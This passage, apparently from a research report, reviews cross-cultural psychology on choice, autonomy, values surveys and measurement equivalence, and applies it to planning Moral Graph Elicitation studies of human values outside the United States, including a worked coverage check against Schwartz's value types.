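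Asking about choices can also influence what people say next. In further studies with Americans, Savani led some participants to see another person's actions as choices. These participants made riskier decisions and were more likely to blame victims. They also became more opposed to policies that benefit society but restrict individual liberty, and more supportive of policies that increase individual freedom. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019), a review of this research, calls the underlying habit of thought a "choice mind-set", in which a person tends to see choices even where there is only one option.

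Later experiments in Singapore support the same conclusion. Students who had just recalled choices, rather than actions, were quicker to recognise words related to independence, but no quicker with other words. MGE participants recall choices and then judge other people's values and stories, so the first task could make them judge values such as "Informed Autonomy" more favourably in the second. Nobody has tested this in an MGE study, although a study could easily ask half the participants about choices and the other half about actions.

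### Choosing without following one's own preferences

*Let Your Preference Be Your Guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) compared how middle-class Indians and North Americans choose consumer products. Across six studies, both groups formed preferences at similar speeds, but Indians took longer to choose and were less likely to choose what they personally preferred.

This is a problem for anyone who infers people's values from their preferences, but not necessarily for MGE, which separates the two. An Indian shopper who passes over her favourite pen must be choosing on some other basis, such as what suits the occasion or what her sister would think of it. If she can describe what she considered, an interviewer can record it on a card. The experiments don't show whether she could, and choosing a pen is very different from deciding how to treat one's parents.

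A better-known experiment with pens suggests that such differences may be smaller than they first appear. Heejung Kim and Hazel Markus (1999) let people choose a pen from a small set in which one colour was less common than the other. Americans were much more likely than East Asians to take the uncommon colour, which seemed to show that Americans want to be unique. That study had only 56 participants. *Selecting the special or choosing the common* reports a repeat with 729 participants, in which 62.5% of Americans and 50% of Chinese participants took the uncommon colour.

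In the original study, the correlation between culture and choice of pen was 0.50, so culture accounted for about 25% of the variation. In the replication, the correlation was in the same direction but only 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation, so a person's nationality barely predicted which pen they took. Chinese participants also took the uncommon colour more often than in the original study, perhaps because Chinese society had changed. Comparisons from the 1990s may therefore be unreliable for planning a study in China today.

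### When a mother chooses

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) tested whether children work harder at a task they have chosen themselves. In one study, an experimenter showed children aged seven to nine six piles of word puzzles and six marker pens. Half of the children were Anglo American. The other half had Japanese or Chinese immigrant parents and spoke their parents' language at home. Some children chose a pile and a pen themselves, some had the experimenter choose for them, and others were told that their mothers had chosen.

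Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and Asian American children when they believed their mothers had chosen. In her book *The Art of Choosing* (2010), Iyengar says that Asian American children who believed their mothers had chosen solved 30% more puzzles than those who chose for themselves, and twice as many as those who got Ms. Smith's choice. A second study, with a computer game for learning arithmetic, found a similar pattern when classmates made the choices. Choices by strangers did not have this effect, so the Asian American children cared who was choosing and were not simply more willing to be told what to do.

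The choices were trivial, and all the children lived in the United States. In a series of studies in Hong Kong, Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice*, tested whether the effect depends on how close a child is to the person choosing. The first study involved 56 pupils, averaging almost 11 years old, in optional after-school courses. Of these, 33 had chosen their own course and 23 said their mothers had chosen it. On a six-point scale, pupils who chose for themselves rated their motivation at 5.09 on average, compared with 4.51 for the others, a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations.

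On average, then, Chinese children who had chosen for themselves were more motivated. But the gap depended on how close they felt to their mothers. If R is a child's closeness to the mother, in standard deviations above or below average, the results fit the line

$$\text{effect of choosing} = 0.18 - 0.27R$$

where the effect is a standardised regression coefficient. For children who were one standard deviation less close than average, the effect was 0.45. For children who were one standard deviation closer than average, it was −0.09, which is not reliably different from zero.

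One weakness of this study is that the researchers did not assign the children to groups. Girls were 18 of the 23 children whose mothers chose for them, but only 13 of the 33 who chose for themselves. Bao and Lam also point out that a close mother may pick what her child would have picked anyway.

To rule this out, they ran an experiment with 58 pupils, who worked on a word puzzle that they had either chosen or believed their mothers had chosen. The puzzles were matched, so neither group had better ones. A study of 48 other pupils replaced mothers with teachers. In both, having a choice again mattered less to children who felt close to the adult. The samples are small, and the experiment with mothers compared just two school classes, with one whole class in each condition. A difference between the classes could have affected the children's motivation, although it would not easily explain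 why closeness mattered.

The last study, with 99 pupils, measured autonomy instead of who had made the choice. Autonomy here means that the children endorsed what they were doing. Autonomy mattered for motivation regardless of how close the children were to their teacher. Bao and Lam conclude that children can lack a choice and still feel autonomous. The same could be true of the eldest son, if he fully endorses going home.

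### Autonomy and independence

Bao and Lam take their idea of autonomy from self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's theory of what motivates people. The theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, not only Americans. Its supporters can say this because they distinguish autonomy from independence. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) write that autonomy concerns volition, while independence concerns "nonreliance on others".

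A woman who asks her father's advice before taking a job, because she trusts his judgment, is acting autonomously, meaning willingly, even though she is not independent of him. A teenager who moves out only because his friends would laugh at him for living at home has independence without autonomy. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) explain in *Autonomy in adolescence* that early work on teenagers treated autonomy as independence, drawing on Peter Blos's theory of how adolescents separate from their parents. Disagreement over how to interpret this separation led researchers to distinguish acting willingly from independence.

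MGE's definition requires only autonomy, not independence. A person can have learned the value from anyone and can involve others in the decision, so the woman who asks her father's advice would qualify. The interview comes closer to assuming independence, because people are asked to find an occasion on which they chose.

The main evidence that autonomy matters outside the West comes from Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003). *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* surveyed 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States about individualist and collectivist practices. For each practice, participants rated possible reasons for engaging in it, from external pressure, through guilt or shame, to believing that the practice is important and having made it part of how they want to live.

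Researchers in this tradition usually combine such ratings into one score:

$$A = 2R_{\text{integrated}} + R_{\text{identified}} - R_{\text{introjected}} - 2R_{\text{external}}$$

Here "integrated" means that the practice fits with the person's other values, "identified" that they consider it important, "introjected" that they would feel guilty or ashamed if they didn't follow it, and "external" that other people reward or demand it. A high score means that people see the practice as their own.

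People in the four countries had taken different practices as their own, but in all four, those who followed their culture's practices for more autonomous reasons reported greater well-being. Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) made a related distinction among Chinese adolescents, and the associations they found did not depend on how collectivist each adolescent was.

These studies suggest that people's endorsement is meaningful in collectivist settings too, which supports a method that relies on it. They cannot show that autonomy causes well-being, since cheerful people may be more inclined to say they agree with what they do. Chirkov and colleagues also found that people identified more with "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals, than with "vertical" ones, which rank them. A participant in Kano who defers to an elder may therefore do so without fully endorsing the practice.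 An interviewer should not assume that everyone who accepts an elder's authority holds it as a value.

### Can someone feel obliged and still be willing?

Critics of self-determination theory object that the theory and its measures treat feeling obliged as the opposite of being willing. They do not deny that people can endorse their duties.

This kind of scoring formula can give a deeply held duty the same score as indifference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman looks after her parents because she believes in it and has made it part of her life, and she feels no guilt or pressure. On a scale from 1 to 5, she rates the first two reasons 5 and guilt and pressure 1, so she scores 10 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 12. Her cousin believes in it just as strongly, but would be ashamed not to do it and knows that the whole family expects it. She rates all four reasons 5 and scores 10 + 5 − 5 − 10 = 0.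 Someone who barely cares and rates all four reasons 1 also scores 0.

Joan Miller and her colleagues have evidence that the cousin's combination of motives is common in India. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a review of their research, reports that Americans tend to treat helping family and friends as a personal choice, while Indians tend to treat it as a duty that comes with a role. Americans associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, but Indians associate high satisfaction with both.

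In one of these papers, *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency* (2011), Miller, Das and Chakravarthy asked people in both countries about helping when others strongly expected it and when they did not. Americans associated strong expectations with less satisfaction and less of a sense of choice, but Indians did not. Savani found that Indians see fewer of their actions as choices, but Savani's Indian participants were more inclined to see a choice when responding to others, and Miller's cases all involved helping someone. The two sets of results are compatible if Indians can feel that they chose to do what was expected of them, while Americans find this harder.

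This evidence weakens the case for treating social pressure as separate from values. The words "my family expected it" do not by themselves show whether the speaker wanted to do what she did. An American who says them may well be explaining that she did not really want to, while an Indian may be giving one of her reasons for wanting to.

Buchtel (2011) describes making this mistake herself while teaching at a high school in Hunan, China. When she thanked her students for helping her, they replied with a smile, "Oh, it's just my duty." She was quite insulted, because she took this to mean that they would rather not have helped, even though they smiled as she would have expected with "My pleasure!" A chatbot would not see the smile, and might conclude from the reply that no value was involved. Markus (2016) warns that explaining people's actions with the wrong model of motivation can make them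 seem irrational, deficient or immoral.

Defenders of self-determination theory can reply that the students were autonomous because they had made the duty their own. That may be right, but researchers can't easily test it if they infer autonomy whenever someone seems motivated. For example, Bao and Lam's studies of mothers' and teachers' choices did not measure autonomy, so the idea that the children felt autonomous is only a possible explanation.

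Tripathi (2018) measured behaviour because self-reports can be an unreliable guide to what motivates people. The study recorded how much work professionals in the United States and India did, and for how long, on a voluntary online task of judging the quality of posters. Instructions that emphasised autonomy made Americans do more but Indians do less. This does not refute the theory, because telling people that they are free to choose is not the same as getting them to endorse a task. But MGE's participants are also volunteers, so a chatbot that keeps assuring Indians that the choice is entirely theirs may get less effort from them.

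### More than two kinds of self

Most of these researchers draw on a distinction that Markus and Shinobu Kitayama made in 1991. People with an *independent* self see themselves as separate and unique, with their own inner attributes. People with an *interdependent* self see themselves as part of a group and try to fit in. Markus and Kitayama thought the independent self was typical of the West and the interdependent self of the East. Hernandez and Iyengar extended the idea to motivation in *What Drives Whom*, proposing that people in independent cultures see themselves as acting individually and people in interdependent cultures as acting collectively.

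The evidence is poor for the simple rule this suggests, that MGE should work in the West and need changing elsewhere. A meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) found that European Americans were not more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and not less collectivist than Japanese people or Koreans. Among Asian groups, only Chinese participants differed greatly from European Americans in both individualism and collectivism. In *Self-Construal Scales Lack Validity* (2003), Levine and colleagues reviewed studies that measured independent and interdependent selves directly, and found that the predicted cultural differences were weak, inconsistent or absent.

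Both reviews depend on questionnaires, which may be a poor way to measure how people think about themselves. People might not rate themselves highly on a trait that everyone around them shares. But if the questionnaires do not work, there is also less reason to believe any particular ranking of countries.

Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy*, tried to improve both the theory and the measures. They surveyed 2,924 students in 16 countries to develop a new model, and tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They replaced the single contrast with seven:

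- being different from others or similar to them
- being self-contained or connected to others
- directing oneself or being receptive to influence
- relying on oneself or depending on others
- expressing oneself or keeping harmony
- pursuing one's own interests or being committed to others
- being consistent across situations or varying with them

Vignoles and colleagues found that groups combine forms of independence and interdependence in many ways, so a society can be independent in some respects and interdependent in others. The combination varies with a country's wealth, religious heritage and individualism. Kuba Krys and colleagues (2022) argued that Latin Americans hold values at least as collectivist as those of East Asians, but in most of these respects see themselves as at least as independent as Westerners do. A version of MGE adapted for Japan could therefore work less well in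 Mexico than the original.

The seven contrasts are also more useful for planning than a single label, because they affect different parts of the method. If people value harmony over self-expression, they may approve a card that misrepresents them. If they are receptive to influence, a leading question could distort their answers more. If they think a good person behaves differently with a father, a customer and a friend, a value they describe in one context may not apply in another. These links are inferences, but a pilot study could test each one.

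People within a country also differ. Markus and Schwartz reviewed evidence that choice means something different to working-class Westerners than to the university-educated people who take part in most research. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011), in *When choice does not equal freedom*, found that working-class Americans were less likely than middle-class Americans to associate choice with freedom, and more likely to associate it with difficulty and negative feelings. In another of their studies, working-class observers preferred a shirt that a woman had accepted from someone else to one she had chosen herself.

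Klingefjord and colleagues did not match their American sample to the population by class. They could look for some of these problems in the United States, for example by checking whether participants without a degree find it harder to think of a meaningful choice.

### The true self and what makes life meaningful

MGE relies on people's ability to recognise when someone has become wiser. One reason to expect this ability in many cultures is that people in several cultures seem to share a belief about personal change. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (De Freitas et al., 2018) studied whether people think everyone is morally good deep down. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. They tended to see improvements as the true self emerging. The effect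 was similar in direction and size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and held even for Americans with a low opinion of human nature.

This suggests that people in these countries could make sense of a transition story in which someone discovers what an old value was really about. But if people readily believe that a change for the better reveals who someone really is, they may approve of any story that ends with a nicer person. The study doesn't show that people discover their true selves by looking inward, or that someone who has become more obedient has become wiser.

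The largest relevant survey of what people consider part of living well is the Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021). Pew asked roughly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies to describe in their own words what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives. Family was the most common answer in 14 of the 17. The exceptions were Spain, where health came first; South Korea, where material well-being did; and Taiwan, where people most often mentioned their society.

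The survey shows that people in all of these places can answer an open question about meaning, which is encouraging for an interview method. But it did not include Nigeria, China, the United Arab Emirates or any poor country. Its wording also leans towards what makes a life satisfying, so people may have left out duties they care about but do not find fulfilling.

The South Korean result is difficult for MGE because an interviewer might treat money as merely a means and ask what the participant wants it for. Some South Koreans probably did mean that money lets them look after their families. Others may have meant that freedom from poverty is itself part of a good life, especially if they remember being poor. South Koreans were also unusually likely to name only one thing, so they may care about family as much as people elsewhere do. A short survey answer cannot settle these questions, but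 an MGE interviewer could ask participants what they meant.

### How the results bear on the five assumptions

The evidence is strongest against the assumption that people see themselves as choosing among options, and more favourable to the assumption that their endorsement matters.

| Evidence | Relevant result | Bearing on MGE's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Savani | Indians are less likely than Americans to call important decisions choices | Weakens the assumption that there was a choice among options |
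| *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice* | Moral options reduce the sense of choice and affect where people look | Weakens the assumption of a choice; supports the link between values and attention |
| Savani and colleagues | Indians rely less on their own preferences | Leaves open whether their criteria lie in their own attention |
| Iyengar and Lepper | Asian American children work hardest when their mothers choose | Weakens the assumption of a choice |
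| Bao and Lam | Close relationships reduce the importance of choosing, but not of autonomy | Weakens the assumption of a choice; supports reliance on endorsement |
| Chirkov and colleagues | Autonomy goes with well-being in four countries | Supports reliance on endorsement |
| Miller, Das and Chakravarthy | For Indians, strong expectations do not reduce satisfaction | Weakens the separation of values from rules and social pressure |
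| Vignoles and colleagues | Groups are independent in some ways and interdependent in others | Weakens any claim that all five assumptions hold in the West and fail elsewhere |
| De Freitas and colleagues | People in four countries see moral improvement as the true self emerging | Supports, indirectly, the idea of learning that a person would endorse |
| Pew | People name sources of meaning, including material well-being | Mixed on whether people can tell means from parts of a good life |

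### Duties that people endorse but did not choose

For a team running MGE in India, the main danger is that participants will talk easily about their choices and leave out duties they never saw as choices. A woman asked to describe an important choice she made may talk about picking a college course. She may never mention supporting her brother's family for ten years, because it never occurred to her not to. The interviewer would still get a good story and a good card, and she would probably say that the card represented her. The moral graph would then include what she considers when she has options and omit the commitments she would never give up.

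A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, since everyone would be answering the same question, and a high completion rate wouldn't reveal it. Excluding people who can't think of a choice would be even worse, because the study would lose some of the people with the strongest commitments. The remaining participants would look more individualist than their population as a whole, and the researchers could mistake this for evidence that their definition works well in that population.

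The studies of autonomy suggest that the team can keep asking whether people endorse what they do. But it should not assume that people will think of their duties when asked about their choices. A participant who says "I had no choice" may have been forced, or may be describing something she believes in completely, and the interviewer has to find out which.

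## Using Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey to plan a study

If participants leave out duties they never saw as choices, a team can't discover this from the cards alone. The team needs an independent record of what people in that society care about. The largest such records come from research on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981. Both can help a team decide where to run MGE and notice what its interviews have missed, although neither measures values in MGE's sense.

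### Schwartz's circle of goals

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that matter to a person across many situations. His 1992 theory distinguishes ten types, which he arranges in a circle:

- self-direction: thinking and acting independently
- stimulation: novelty and excitement
- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: success by the standards of one's society
- power: status and control over people or resources
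- security: safety and stability for oneself and one's society
- conformity: not upsetting others or breaking expectations
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

Universalism is next to self-direction, which closes the circle. Neighbouring types are usually compatible, and types on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who leaves a steady job to travel gains stimulation but loses security. In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower types. They split conformity, for instance, into obeying rules and not upsetting people.

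Researchers have tested Schwartz's theory in more than 80 countries by checking whether people who rate one type of value highly also tend to rate its neighbours on the predicted circle highly. Most samples roughly matched this circle. This is good evidence that people in many places face similar trade-offs between values, but it doesn't show that the theory's list of values is complete, since participants could only rate what was on the questionnaire.

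The first questionnaire gave people abstract terms, such as "social order", and asked how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. The answers fit the circle poorly in some samples from sub-Saharan Africa, India, Malaysia and rural parts of poorer countries. Either these people organised their values differently or the task was too abstract for them. In 2001 Schwartz and his colleagues tried short portraits instead, each describing what matters to a person, and asked participants how much that person was like them. With this method the circle appeared in a representative South African sample and among Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, so the task was probably at least part of the problem. MGE asks people to describe their own attention, which is harder than either questionnaire, so a team that gets poor cards in a rural area should check whether the task was too hard before concluding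 anything about the people.

The eldest son in the invented example, who moved home to care for his parents, would probably say that he resembled the portraits for benevolence, conformity and tradition. His ratings would show a sense of duty that his card, "Devoted Presence", left out, but they would not cover his mother's walking, which the card did record. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that moral psychologists mostly study broad motives, which are too vague for judging a chatbot's reply. That is a fair criticism of using such motives as training targets, but their breadth is useful for planning a study because two people with very different lives can rate the same portrait.

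### The World Values Survey and its map

In each participating country, interviewers question a representative sample of adults, usually at least 1,200. The latest complete wave, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2022, and the organisers planned the eighth for 2024 to 2026. The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020) combines part of the seventh wave with the European Values Study, a similar project. Nigeria and China took part in the seventh wave, but the United Arab Emirates did not.

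The questions cover religion, family, work, politics and trust. Many, such as whether men make better political leaders than women, are about opinions rather than values in either Schwartz's or MGE's sense. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combined some of the answers into two scales and plotted each country's average on a map. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions. Sweden is high on both axes. The United States is high on self-expression but fairly traditional for a rich country, while China is secular but closer to the survival end.

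Welzel later replaced self-expression with "emancipative values". The index of these values combines twelve questions, three on each of four subjects: independence and obedience in children; the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality; equality between men and women; and people's say in public life (Sokolov, 2018, *The Index of Emancipative Values*). Wanting children to be obedient lowers a person's score.

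*Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) points out that a middling score on such a combination could mean that someone is tolerant of homosexuality, or wants children to be independent, or is moderate about both. Two countries could therefore be in the same place on the map for different reasons. A team choosing where to run MGE should look at the separate answers as well as the map.

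### Whether the same answer means the same thing

Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in each population. One of Welzel's twelve questions shows what can go wrong. Interviewers ask whether homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Welzel uses it, along with the questions about abortion and divorce, to measure a general attitude to personal freedom that he calls "choice". In simplified form, the statistical model is

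$$\text{answer} = a_g + b_g \times \text{attitude} + \text{error}$$

where $a_g$ is the starting point for answers in country $g$ and $b_g$ is how much the answer rises as the attitude becomes more favourable. Suppose that two people in different countries have the same attitude, with a value of 3. If $a$ is 1 in both countries but $b$ is 2 in one and 0.5 in the other, their expected answers are 7 and 2.5. Anyone who compared the answers directly would wrongly conclude that the two people disagreed about personal freedom in general.

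Statisticians distinguish three levels of equivalence. Configural equivalence, the weakest, requires only that the same questions reflect the same attitude in each country. Metric equivalence also requires $b$ to be the same everywhere, so that a one-point difference in attitude has the same effect on answers. Scalar equivalence requires $a$ to be the same too. Researchers normally want all three before they compare countries' averages.

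In the supplement to his article, Sokolov reports that answers about homosexuality were only weakly related to general attitudes to "choice" in several Muslim-majority countries, including Pakistan, Algeria and Saudi Arabia. He suggests that religion is the reason, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows divorce and abortion in some circumstances. Some respondents may also conceal a tolerant view. A better translation wouldn't fix either problem. Sokolov still doesn't dismiss the answers, because the averages correctly show that acceptance of homosexuality is low in these countries.

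### The dispute over comparing countries

In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey's main scales on data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that for the most part people's scores were not comparable across countries, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". But their evidence on emancipative values was limited, because they used eleven of the twelve questions and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with one country each in three of those four.

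Sokolov tested all ten zones and reached the same conclusion. In every zone, at least one question was barely related to what it was supposed to measure, or related in the wrong direction. The index failed even the configural test. Only "choice" passed the stricter tests, and this required using a newer method that allows small differences between countries and leaving out a few countries in some waves.

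Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that critics were applying the wrong standard. Their index is meant to describe societies, not individual personalities, and its parts need not go together in each person. Similarly, one can measure a household's wealth by adding up a house, savings and a car without expecting people with large savings to own expensive cars. On this view, the total should be judged by whether it predicts anything. They say that their measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in many indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance across about 100 countries. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel adds that the usual tests lead scholars to reject measures that are strongly linked to real-world conditions.

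Sokolov answers that averaging doesn't remove errors that affect a whole country. For example, people in two countries might approve of something equally, but if those in one country tend to choose the end of a four-point scale and those in the other avoid it, the averages could be close to 4 and 3. Such errors can also exaggerate the correlations that Welzel and Inglehart rely on. When Sokolov adjusted "choice" for measurement error, its correlation with willingness to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44. That change is small, but "choice" is the part of the index that has the fewest measurement problems, and he could not make the same adjustment for the rest.

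In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argued that many tests of measurement invariance fail because the answer scales have fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on a 10-point scale, there is little variation left to correlate with other answers, however people understand the question. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, called key parts of this argument conceptually and statistically incorrect. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied in *Against the Mainstream* that they could prove the point mathematically.

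A team planning an MGE study doesn't have to settle this dispute. It needs populations that differ a great deal in a relevant way, and a large gap in their answers to a specific question is enough to suggest that they do. For the abortion scenario, the most relevant questions are those in "choice", which are also the most comparable. The dispute matters much more if a team wants to say that one country values autonomy exactly twice as much as another, or to explain its results by small differences on the map.

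### Questionnaires that start elsewhere

In 1987 the Chinese Culture Connection, a group led by the psychologist Michael Bond in Hong Kong, published a questionnaire now known as the Chinese Value Survey. Bond had asked Chinese social scientists to name values basic to Chinese people, and built a list of 40, including filial piety, thrift and having a sense of shame. Students in 22 countries rated these values. Three of the four dimensions in the results resembled ones that Geert Hofstede had found with a Western questionnaire. The fourth, which Bond's group called Confucian work dynamism, had no equivalent in Hofstede's results, and one of Hofstede's dimensions had no equivalent in theirs. Twenty-two national averages are very few for this kind of analysis, but the study suggests that the dimensions researchers find depend partly on whose list of values they use.

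Moral foundations theory has had a similar problem. According to the theory, people's moral judgments draw on a small set of intuitive concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first questionnaire for measuring these concerns did not work well in many countries. In Iran, Mohammad Atari, Jesse Graham and Morteza Dehghani (2020) found that they could not compare Iranian scores directly with American ones. When they interviewed Iranians about morality, they found another set of values, *qeirat*, which concerns protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the country. This is encouraging for MGE because the open interviews uncovered values that the questionnaire did not cover.

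Atari, Haidt and colleagues then built a second questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They wrote 116 statements and narrowed them down to 50 with data from India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They tested those 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other nations, including Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, and kept 36. They also split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned).

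Atari and colleagues checked equivalence by calculating the share of each foundation's statistical parameters that differed between nations, and accepted up to 25%. For intercepts, the baseline levels of people's answers, care passed easily at 5.3% and loyalty narrowly at 24.6%, but purity failed at 39.5%. The purity statement that differed most between nations was about treating the body as a temple that houses something sacred.

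American researchers often divide the foundations into "individualizing" ones, which protect individuals, and "binding" ones, which hold groups together. But in 16 of the 19 nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) also found little support for the division in a survey of 3,619 people in seven countries about duties to future generations. A team should therefore be wary of sorting values cards into individual and group values and treating the result as a measure of culture, because a Nigerian, for example, may not see caring for a relative and respecting an elder as different kinds of morality.

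These later questionnaires are broader, but researchers still chose the categories. Atari and colleagues decided on six foundations before collecting data. Hiromitsu and colleagues took most of their twelve principles from Western philosophy. To compensate, they added ideas such as authority and purity from moral foundations theory, which American psychologists developed.

### A nation is not one culture

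Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared how much people's values differ between countries with how much they differ within them. They used data from Schwartz's first questionnaire, given to teachers and students in 67 countries, his portrait questionnaire in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. In all three datasets, people within a country differed from one another far more than countries' averages did. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity seemed to be an value that people within a country share and that differs between countries.

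The averages and spreads that Atari and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of the same kind. Nationality accounts for about 14% of the differences between people in care, 17% in authority and 30% in purity. Without Japan, which had the lowest average on every foundation except purity, the figures for care and authority fall to about 7% and 8%. Japanese respondents may care less about these foundations, or they may just avoid high numbers on questionnaires. The figure for purity hardly changes without Japan, but averages for purity are the hardest to compare.

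In the same data, grouping people as Muslim, Christian or non-religious explains roughly as much of the variation in purity scores as grouping them by their 19 nations. Muslims averaged 3.94 out of 5 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religion and nationality overlap, however, since 94% of the Egyptians were Muslim.

So 500 MGE interviews in Nigeria would produce a graph of people who disagree with one another, probably along lines of religion, region, age and class, rather than a single set of "Nigerian values". The study would need to find out which of these divisions matter, because a result that held for Christians in Lagos might not hold for Muslims in Kano.

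### Choosing populations that differ

A common shortcut is to choose countries that are culturally far from the United States. Atari and colleagues use an index of cultural distance that runs from 0, for identical populations, to 1. On this index, South Africa is 0.076 from the United States, Japan 0.115, Nigeria 0.130 and Egypt 0.234. There is no figure for the United Arab Emirates.

Japan and Nigeria are almost equally far from the United States but are very different from each other. Nigerians averaged 4.11 on loyalty and 3.80 on purity, while the Japanese averaged 2.66 and 2.63. A team that tried MGE in only one of them could easily mistake a local difficulty for a general one. Running it in both would show whether the same step fails in each.

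Better still, a team can start from the part of the method it doubts. If it suspects that the interview turns religious commands into personal preferences, it should choose populations that differ in religious practice, perhaps within one country, where more people share a language and similar institutions. If it worries about how the method handles people who see themselves mainly through their relationships, a ranking of countries by religiosity will not help much.

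The people a team can recruit may also differ less across countries than the countries' populations do. Hiromitsu and colleagues found that their Chinese respondents' preferences among moral principles were close to those of Americans and French people. But they recruited online, and their samples in China and other emerging economies were younger and more urban than those countries' populations. A team that tested MGE on a similar sample could conclude that the method works in China when it has only worked for young people in Chinese cities.

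### Checking what the cards cover

After the interviews, a team can check its cards against Schwartz's ten types. Two people who know the local culture should separately assign each card to the type that fits best, or to none, and then compare their answers. If they often disagree, the tally of cards per type means little.

Software could help, but a team should check its results. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained models to find Schwartz's 19 types in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Their best combination of models scored 0.332 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A current large model may do better on values cards, because their models were small enough for one ordinary graphics card and a values card contains more information than a single sentence. But the measure gave rare types as much weight as common ones, and the rare types are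 what matter in a coverage check.

Suppose that a team interviews 500 people in a country where most people are religious, and ends up with 85 cards after merging duplicates. The figures here are invented:

| Schwartz's type | Cards | Participants with one of these cards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 24 | 130 |
| Stimulation | 4 | 12 |
| Hedonism | 2 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 30 |
| Power | 1 | 2 |
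| Security | 2 | 21 |
| Conformity | 1 | 9 |
| Tradition | 1 | 34 |
| Benevolence | 25 | 168 |
| Universalism | 14 | 70 |
| None fits | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 85 | 500 |

Some unevenness in the tally is to be expected. Fischer and Schwartz's results suggest that self-direction and benevolence would be common almost anywhere, and few people want a chatbot to pursue power. But conformity, tradition and security have only four cards in total. Because these three values are neighbours on the circle, their low counts look less like chance than low counts for three scattered values would.

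The last column makes the gap look smaller. About 5% of the cards fall into these three types, but 64 people, or 13% of participants, hold them. Of these people, 34 share a single card on tradition. They may all attend to the same things, or the software may have merged several religious and family customs that participants would want to keep apart. The team should reread the original cards before looking for other causes.

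The rest of the gap may exist because these participants care little about custom and safety, either because the population does or because the team recruited young city-dwellers. To find out, the team can give participants the portrait questionnaire after the interview, when it can no longer influence their interview answers. The team should compare each person's rating of tradition with that person's average across all ten types, because some people rate everything highly. If tradition, conformity and security come out low, the interview probably missed little. The team would then need a survey of the wider population to tell whether its sample was unusual.

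If participants rate these types highly but have no cards for them, the interview is a more likely cause of the mismatch. Suppose 150 of the 500 participants began by mentioning a custom, a duty or a danger, but only 64 of them ended up with a card of that kind. The transcripts of the other 86 would show whether they changed their minds or the chatbot led them from the rule to some benefit behind it. The scenarios can have a similar effect, because a question about a child's homework gives people little reason to mention national security, however much they care about it.

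The card format could also be the cause. A coder would probably classify "Devoted Presence" as benevolence, because it lists ways of helping one's parents and omits the son's belief that an eldest son has to go home. To check, the team could ask coders to classify a sample of transcripts and, separately, the cards made from them. If many transcripts fall under conformity or tradition but their cards fall under benevolence, people expressed the duty in the interviews and the chatbot left it out of the cards.

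These causes can occur together, so the team should keep looking after it finds one. Coding the 85 cards from the American trial in the same way would also help. If the American cards had the same gap, the method would be a more likely cause than anything about the new country.

The five cards that fit none of the types deserve particular attention, because researchers can use Schwartz's circle to spot missing values only of the kinds it already includes. One of these cards might be about *qeirat*, or about a duty to ancestors that is only partly about tradition.

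### Attention and wisdom

Surveys can't replace the interviews, because a rating of authority, like a tick beside "honesty", doesn't show what a person means by the value. Nigerians had the highest average score for authority among the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues tested, at 4.21 out of 5. But if two Nigerians both had that score, one might ask whether the girl considering an abortion has spoken to her mother, while the other might ask whether her pastor knows her well enough to help.

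A survey also cannot show which of two values people consider wiser. Many people may rate tradition highly and still think that someone grows wiser by learning when to depart from it. Others may prize independence but expect to outgrow it. So a team that finds too few cards on tradition should go back to participants and ask in a different way, rather than add cards until the proportions match a survey.

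## Choosing participants, languages and the interviewing model

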